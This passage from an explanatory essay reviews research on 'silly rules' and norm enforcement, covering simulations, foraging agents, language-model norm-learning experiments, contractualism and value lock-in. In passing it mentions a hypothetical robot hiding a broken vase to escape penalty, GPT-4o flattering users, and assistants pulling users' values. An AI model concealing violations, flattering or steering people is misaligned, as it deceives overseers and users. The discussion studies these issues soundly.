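| 1.2:0.8 (shaken) | 0.4 | With low c, dense groups mostly collapse within a few timesteps; less dense groups take longer |

In the settled groups, members already know θ well, so they learn nothing useful from silly rules but still bear the cost. The dense groups collapsed quickly at c = 0.02, where punishers lose more than they gain. At d = 0.9 a punisher has ten interactions per timestep and loses 0.02 in each, or 0.2 in total. One of the ten is important, and the punisher has an even chance of being its victim, in which case the expected payoff is 0.2. The expected gain is therefore 0.1, half the cost. (If only bystanders bore the cost, it would be 0.1 and the punisher would just break even.) Non-punishers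 bear no cost and would stay. But once the punishers have gone, the others meet only each other, and the ten interactions of a single timestep move a belief from 30:20 to 30:30.

The same arithmetic gives a maximum density of silly rules, d. A punisher in a group with θ = 0.6 breaks even when c/(1 − d) = 0.1, so the maximum is 0.8 for c = 0.02 and 0.995 for c = 0.0005, the value used in the simulation of failing groups. The benefits of silly rules in the model therefore depend on the rules taking very little effort to enforce.

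The simulation with shaken beliefs and a true θ of 0.6 is the best evidence for the paper's thesis. The only problem in these groups is that their members have lost confidence without good reason. In a dense group, nine in ten meetings let a member see someone else's type without risking a point, so many members regain their confidence before they leave. Even so, a quarter of the dense groups died out, and the survivors typically lost about half their members.

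When θ has dropped to 0.4, a victim loses 0.2 on average in each important interaction, so members do best to leave. Dense groups find this out sooner, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their faster collapse "adaptability". The term makes sense only because anyone who leaves the simulated group gets a safe payoff of 0. It also matters that types are fixed, so no member can respond to weak enforcement by starting to punish. In a real village whose members have nowhere else to go, quick agreement that the rules are no longer enforced could be the worst outcome available.

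### What a machine could get wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of two errors that an AI could make if it did not distinguish silly rules from important ones. One is misjudging which rules it will find in a new place. Important rules serve a purpose, so they vary between places only when something causes them to, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. An AI that treated the two alike would overestimate the chance that another country has a familiar dress code and underestimate the chance that it has a rule against speeding.

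The other error is that a machine might treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally valuable. This does no harm as long as it can keep all of them. But when keeping them all has serious downsides, such a machine would presumably cut back on each rule equally, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should protect the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. For example, a robot guiding people out of a burning temple should ignore the rule about head coverings but still avoid trampling anyone.

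That advice conflicts with the contract paper's example of the sacred vase, where Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted the robot to notice that patients believed breaking the vase would anger the gods. The rule protecting the vase looks silly if judged only by material benefit, so a robot following the advice should smash the vase when in a hurry. The definition works well for explaining why a rule might exist, but it is much less suited to deciding which rule to break because it deliberately leaves out what the rule means to people.

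Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether a large number of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would have the same effect as a drop in density, because people would have fewer chances to see anyone enforce anything. In the model, the effect could be worse if people mistake each indifferent machine for a non-punisher. Suppose 60 percent of people are punishers and 30 percent of those a person meets are machines. The share of punishers will then seem to be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and a sound group will look like a failing one. The researchers also wonder whether machines that do enforce silly rules would make the rules become rigid and lose their value as signals.

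### Does enforcing a dress code reveal anything about theft?

In the model, punishers punish violations of every rule, silly or important, and members send their signals before they learn which kind of rule applies. These assumptions are the only reason a silly interaction is exactly as informative as an important one.

A weaker link has some support. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of how children develop concern for others, argues that someone who enforces an arbitrary convention when the breach doesn't affect them shows that they care about the group's ways in themselves. Such a person is probably also more likely than average to object to theft. Observers may also generalise from what they see. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement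 and apply them to new violations.

But confronting a thief is riskier than laughing at a man's feathers. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* also found that mild sanctions are less effective over time. If a group enforces its silly rules by mockery and its important ones by something riskier, a newcomer could see a lot of mockery and still wrongly predict what would happen after a theft. The argument holds only if people's willingness to mock predicts their willingness to confront a thief, which the simulations don't test.

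The model also makes obedience perfect evidence of enforcement, because scofflaws obey only when they face a punisher. But most people under a dress code put on the hat without thinking about punishment, so a visitor who sees many hats may learn only that people there like them. Arbitrary customs can even persist where nobody punishes on behalf of others. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes one community of chimpanzees that hold hands while grooming and another that hold the partner's elbow, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves regard third-party punishment as distinctively human.

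The model also does not explain why anyone would be a punisher. Punishers lose c and otherwise receive what everyone else receives. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish at their own expense provide a public good, which those who cooperate without punishing can exploit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, in which signalling keeps non-punishers from free-riding. The 2019 simulations hold each member's type fixed, so they cannot show whether a high density of silly rules would reduce the number of punishers.

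### Known rules and uncounted costs

Members of the simulated groups know all the rules from the start and are unsure only about enforcement, whereas an AI that arrives among the Awá can see people reacting but doesn't know what the rules are. The model therefore shows how silly rules could help people who already belong to a group. The paper suggests that silly rules would also help a machine learn the group's rules, but does not model this. This may be because the idea came from work on human rule systems. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity*, had presented it as an account of those systems in a conference session on collective enforcement in Montreal that June. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) later included learning in an experiment with simulated berry foragers.

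Taking the rules as given also leaves out who made them. *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint* points out that particular people create and uphold norms, and may benefit when others adopt them. A dress code that a few powerful men impose on women could be highly legible and still exist for the men's benefit.

The model leaves out the women's side of this, because it never counts what people lose by obeying. Those people are the scofflaws, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues place outside the group to keep the mathematics manageable. Including their losses can reverse the result. At d = 0.9 there are nine silly interactions for each important one, and with θ = 0.6 the scofflaw obeys in 5.4 of the nine on average. The important interaction brings its victim an expected 0.2. If scofflaws lost about 0.04 each time they obeyed a silly rule, their losses would cancel the whole gain.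 Real silly rules can be much more burdensome, as four hours a day of arrow-making suggests.

### Other explanations of arbitrary rules

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that a rule can survive without any benefit. According to the review *Punishment*, their result is that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, members punish both rule-breakers and anyone who obeys the rule but fails to punish others. Someone who privately finds the hat rule pointless then has reason to wear the hat and to scold people who don't. Since everyone is in the same position, the rule can last indefinitely whatever it requires. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls the punishment of non-punishers a questionable assumption about real people. The Awá example offers no evidence of it, since nobody reports villagers punishing those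 who declined to mock.

The two accounts complement each other. Boyd and Richerson explain how a silly rule could persist once a group has it, but their explanation applies equally to any other rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an advantage that groups with many silly rules might have over others, but their model has no process by which a group gains or drops a rule. Competition between groups could be that process, as long as the rules place little burden on the group.

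The legibility account expects silly rules to place little burden on people, but *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* argues that a norm evolves because it burdens the individual, whether or not it benefits the group, so harmful norms are as likely to evolve as useful ones. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* also reports a laboratory experiment in which people upheld norms that did no good. Participants may have felt that those who contributed could demand the same of others, or that people with resources ought to share. The experiment could not tell these motives apart, and neither involves testing whether the group's other rules are still enforced. A survey of silly rules across many societies could help decide between the theories. If most of the rules turned out to be burdensome to follow and enforce, that would count against the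 legibility account.

Another explanation, at least for rules about visible things like dress and speech, is that they mark group identity. Suppose that in one village 90 percent of people follow a certain inheritance custom and 90 percent wear blue, with no link between the two, and in the next village only 10 percent do either. If the villages mix in equal numbers, 82 percent of those wearing blue will follow the custom, although wearing blue did not predict this within either village. People can now use clothing to find partners who share their customs, and they have little reason to dress misleadingly, because a mismatch is bad for both sides. On this account, differences in dress should be sharpest along the borders between groups, where people most need to tell each other apart. The legibility account does not predict this pattern, because it implies that silly rules are useful wherever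 members can watch each other, including deep inside a group's territory.

The Awá example only partly supports either account. Bright feathers are easy to see and could mark a man as an outsider, but a stranger would hardly know whether the arrows in someone's hut were warm. Other villagers would know, which favours the legibility account. But if Hernando and colleagues are right that making arrows is part of a man's identity, most Awá men would keep their arrows in the smoke even if nobody were willing to punish them for letting the arrows cool, and a warm arrow would reveal very little about enforcement.

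## How the ideas were tested and received (2020 to 2026)

In the groups that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated in 2019, agents knew every rule from the start and did not have to learn how to punish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then worked with Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo, of the AI company DeepMind, to study agents that start with no knowledge and must learn both to punish and to obey. They described the experiment in 2020 in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, and more fully in the journal *PNAS* in 2022.

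### The poisonous berry

In the 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents at a time into a small two-dimensional world where berries of 24 colours are plentiful. Each agent is a separate neural network that receives only the pixels around it as input and begins by acting at random. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 time steps, and from then on every berry is worth less to the agent. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the harm.

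Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at each other. In the first of three conditions, nothing is taboo. In the second, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot. In the third, the silly rule is that eating one harmless kind of berry causes the same colour change.

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent that is hit | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | | +4 |
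| Eating a berry after the poison takes effect | +1 | | +1 |
| Punishing a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishing an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Even a correct punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off, about as much as a poisoned agent loses on seven berries. A taboo therefore has to prevent a lot of poisoning before the group benefits, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry doesn't directly prevent any.

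The agents learned to avoid the pink berry only in groups with a taboo. By the end of training, these groups earned more reward than the groups without one, even counting the losses from punishment. Adding the silly rule reduced poisoning further but raised total reward only for a while. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant gain over the useful taboo alone in the fourth, fifth and sixth. Only the gains in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

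The researchers attribute this to practice at punishing. Punishing any violation takes the same skills, since the agent has to spot a marked agent, chase it and aim, whereas obeying has to be learned separately for each berry. With two taboo berries there are more violations early on, so agents get better at punishing sooner, and fast, reliable punishment makes it easier for the others to learn what to avoid. Late in training, groups with the silly rule ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their world contained twice as many. When the researchers placed single agents in a room with only one object, those trained with the silly rule were also quicker to punish a marked agent and slower to approach a pink berry.

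The evidence for this chain of causes is uneven. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on had much less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance. These groups had all punished a lot, so there was less variation among them. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* also reports tests with different numbers of agents and berry types and different delays before the poison acts. The silly rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to trace, but not consistently, and its benefit was largest with eight agents, the number in the main experiment.

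The foraging agents benefit from silly rules by practising enforcement, whereas members of the group in the 2019 model learned from silly rules how reliably others would punish. The experiment does not test the 2019 idea, because its agents never have to decide whether to stay in the group. It also shares a weakness with the earlier model. Both taboos produce the same mark, so skill at enforcing one is guaranteed to carry over to the other.

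The environment also supplied the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, so it remained unclear why anyone would punish. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* provides some evidence on where rules come from. In its experiments, people passed on what they had learned along a chain. The first participants learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was a bad idea. By the fourth generation, participants thought that it was forbidden and that people who did it would be punished. Teachers had increasingly given a command without the explanation, and learners tended to interpret such commands as rules. Mistaken advice could presumably become a silly rule in the same way.

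### A newcomer to the debate

Language models learn a great deal about human rules in training, so testing whether they can learn a new group's rules requires rules that cannot have been in their training data. For *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 silly norms of this kind. Some require a particular symbol or phrase, such as a lightning-bolt emoji, and others require a made-up word, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of her ideas.

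A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, debates hard multiple-choice questions with two copies of GPT-5 nano that follow a hidden norm. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the copies share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining why. Over 50 questions, with three rounds of debate each, the newcomer goes from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

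A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. But the newcomer's instructions did not mention a norm. They were to debate and, if the others would not engage, to find constructive ways to restart the discussion. Most people would suspect they had broken a rule if a new group refused to talk to them. Failing to suspect this is a weakness, but it does not show that the newcomer would be unable to work out the rule if it were looking for one.

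Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model rewrites the newcomer's message to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the message resemble past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that got answers with messages that did not.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe and enforce.

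The modules helped, but how much depended on the model and the design. Newcomers followed the norm 69 percent of the time on average when the module used Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit, the simplest design, had the highest overall rate, at 61 percent. Infer + Edit ranged from 6 percent with Qwen3 8B to 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B.

Some of the failures probably have little to do with understanding norms, since models often count words badly even when told the rule. Newcomers included a required check mark 79 percent of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6 percent of the time. Other results are harder to explain. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2 percent of the time when that was the norm.

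The more important test added personal quirks that nobody enforced. A newcomer could in principle distinguish these quirks from the norm, because an agent without the quirk still got answers. But the modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most quirks. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

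This is weak evidence of confusion in Direct Edit, because that module was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, and quirks are patterns. The Contrastive results are stronger evidence, because that module was instructed to find the smallest rule that explained the difference between the two sets of conversations, and it still copied quirks. Attention to sanctions reduced the copying somewhat.

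Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside. To see whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would take up about half the limit. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, lost over half its task accuracy and over half its norm-following with every module design. The researchers infer that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of room for the answer and the norm.

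They conclude that the problem is not just one of prompting or scale, but their results support this only in part. Gemma 4 31B followed norms about twice as often as the other two module models, and it is far from the strongest system of late 2026. But better norm-following came with more copying, so greater ability may not make models more selective. The experiment cannot show how the strongest models would do, especially if they dropped one habit at a time to see whether the others still answered.

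### What models already know

In their 2018 contract paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not anticipate that machines would learn much of human common sense from text. The robot in their example had no information beyond its reward, which did not cover vases. A language model controlling the same robot would have been trained on a great deal of text about people being careful with other people's belongings.

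*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well models can judge whether to break a rule. In one experiment, four models were given stories in which an AI agent could break a familiar rule, for example by opening a research partner's protected file without permission. In the easy cases, where breaking the rule would do a lot of harm for a small gain, all four were almost always right. The models tested, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are no longer among the strongest.

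This can be read as support for the conjecture that alignment needs norms from outside the reward. Text written by people is such a source, and the models used it, although by a route that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had not considered. It does weaken the suggestion that machines would need special equipment to handle ordinary cases like the vase. (Knowing a norm is also not the same as following it. The text that GPT-4o learned from is full of warnings about flatterers, and it flattered people anyway.)

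Learning a new group's norms is a separate ability, and training on text helps with it least when rules are silly, because silly rules can differ between groups for no reason. The invented norms in *Reading the Room* are an extreme case because prior knowledge doesn't help with them at all. Most real groups are easier. For example, a model deployed at a law firm could predict most of the firm's customs from text about other firms, and would have to learn only the exceptions by observation.

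### From reading norms to building institutions

By 2026 Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell, now working with the machine-learning researcher Rakshit Trivedi, had named and defined the ability they want machines to have. *Normative competence* is the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour they punish, and adjust to them. They measure it by comparing a machine's results across many possible groups with those of an ideal machine that knows each group's rules and enforcement in advance. The smaller the gap, the more competent the machine. The gap cannot always be zero, because if the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even the best learner will make one mistake that the ideal machine avoids. They expect dense sets of rules to help keep the gap small, applying their 2019 argument to machines.

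A competent robot could still break a vase and avoid the penalty by hiding the pieces. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore add *normative compliance*, which they measure by the number of punishable acts a machine commits beyond what is usual in a stable order. This measure includes acts that go unpunished, so the hidden breakage counts against the robot. It is clearer than anything in the 2018 paper, but it leaves the problem of training unsolved.

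They also no longer expect machines to learn everything by observation. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a shop, and a local official urges it to drop one who opposed the official's re-election. The agent may have observed nothing that shows how the community would judge dropping the supplier. They propose institutions that classify conduct for AI agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards, produce training examples and answer agents' questions as they come up. They also want agents to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. If machines replaced human trading partners and did not help enforce the law, people would have less reason to obey it. The 2019 paper had only raised the question of how machines that ignore rules would affect a group.

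These institutions would get their legitimacy from democracy. Their members would be chosen democratically rather than by AI developers. As the three researchers understand it, a democratic order treats everyone as having equal worth and is accountable to its members. This partly answers the objection that a machine might learn unjust norms. Elections alone would not have been enough, since an elected Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act. The requirement of equal worth would have ruled the Act out, but someone has to judge whether a community's institutions meet that requirement, and a machine built to defer to those institutions is badly placed to do so.

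### Reception outside the authors' circle

Much of the research that builds on silly rules is by people who have worked with Hadfield or Hadfield-Menell. Leibo, Köster and eleven others published a theory of appropriateness in 2026, a general account of what makes behaviour fitting in a given setting. Wynn and colleagues cite both this theory and the silly-rules paper for the claim that arbitrary rules help keep a normative order stable. This work is more a continuation of the foraging research than an independent assessment of it.

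The contract paper has received more attention from outsiders. LaCroix and Bengio assessed its analogy in detail, while *Law Informs Code* and Kolt considered the legal side. Carlier and Davidson discussed principal-agent theory as a whole on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion.

Levine and colleagues cite the contract paper only in passing, for the point that AI systems must be able to follow and interpret human rules, and do not cite the silly-rules paper. Their proposal is still a serious alternative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine to predict what a community would punish, whereas the proposal in *Contractualism* is based on what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain fairly. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author, had already argued for a contractualist approach on the Alignment Forum in 2022.

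One way to define the ideal agreement is to multiply together what each party gains from it. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16. If one gains 7 and the other 1, the total gain is the same but the product is only 7, so this measure favours agreements that leave nobody far behind. Working out the best agreement takes time and computing power, however. *Resource-rational contractualism* therefore has the machine choose a method m, such as following a known rule or simulating a negotiation, to maximise

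E[product of gains under m − cost of using m],

where E stands for the expected value. A rule is good enough for a routine case, and a simulated negotiation is worth its cost when the case is unusual and the stakes are high.

The experiment that showed how well models handle easy cases also included hard ones, in which breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. Models that Levine and colleagues told to follow rules often got these wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers, and models told to choose their own method came in between. The scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers defined the right answer as the one that brings mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told models to look for that. The experiment shows that models can reason this way, but not that the conclusions they reach are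 right.

The two approaches differ most over unjust rules. Under contractualism, a person escaping from slavery would be a party to the imagined agreement and would never accept the Fugitive Slave Act, but a machine that relied on predicting punishment might enforce it. Contractualism handles silly rules less well. A simulated negotiation would keep a rule about head coverings only if the machine understood what the rule meant to the people who follow it, which is hard to learn without watching them.

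Both approaches must also handle norms that change while machines are in use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, and its actions based on that estimate pull the user's values back towards it. The danger is *value lock-in*, where people and their assistants agree with each other but fall behind a changing world.

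A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v and a person adapts to them at rate w. The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate with strength α, and updates the estimate at rate λ. If nothing else influences the person, the model's equations imply that the person's values settle at a distance of

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

behind what the conditions call for. With no pull from the assistant, the distance is v/w. If α and λ are both 0.1, it doubles. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, with λ at 0.01, it is eleven times as large.

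This favours machines that read norms as they operate, rather than relying on their training, as Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell also recommend. But it creates a difficulty for them too. If assistants influence what people disapprove of, a machine that predicts disapproval is partly predicting the effects of machines like itself. How serious this is depends on the size of α, which the model assumes and does not measure. Tomašev and colleagues do cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, including one where short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months.
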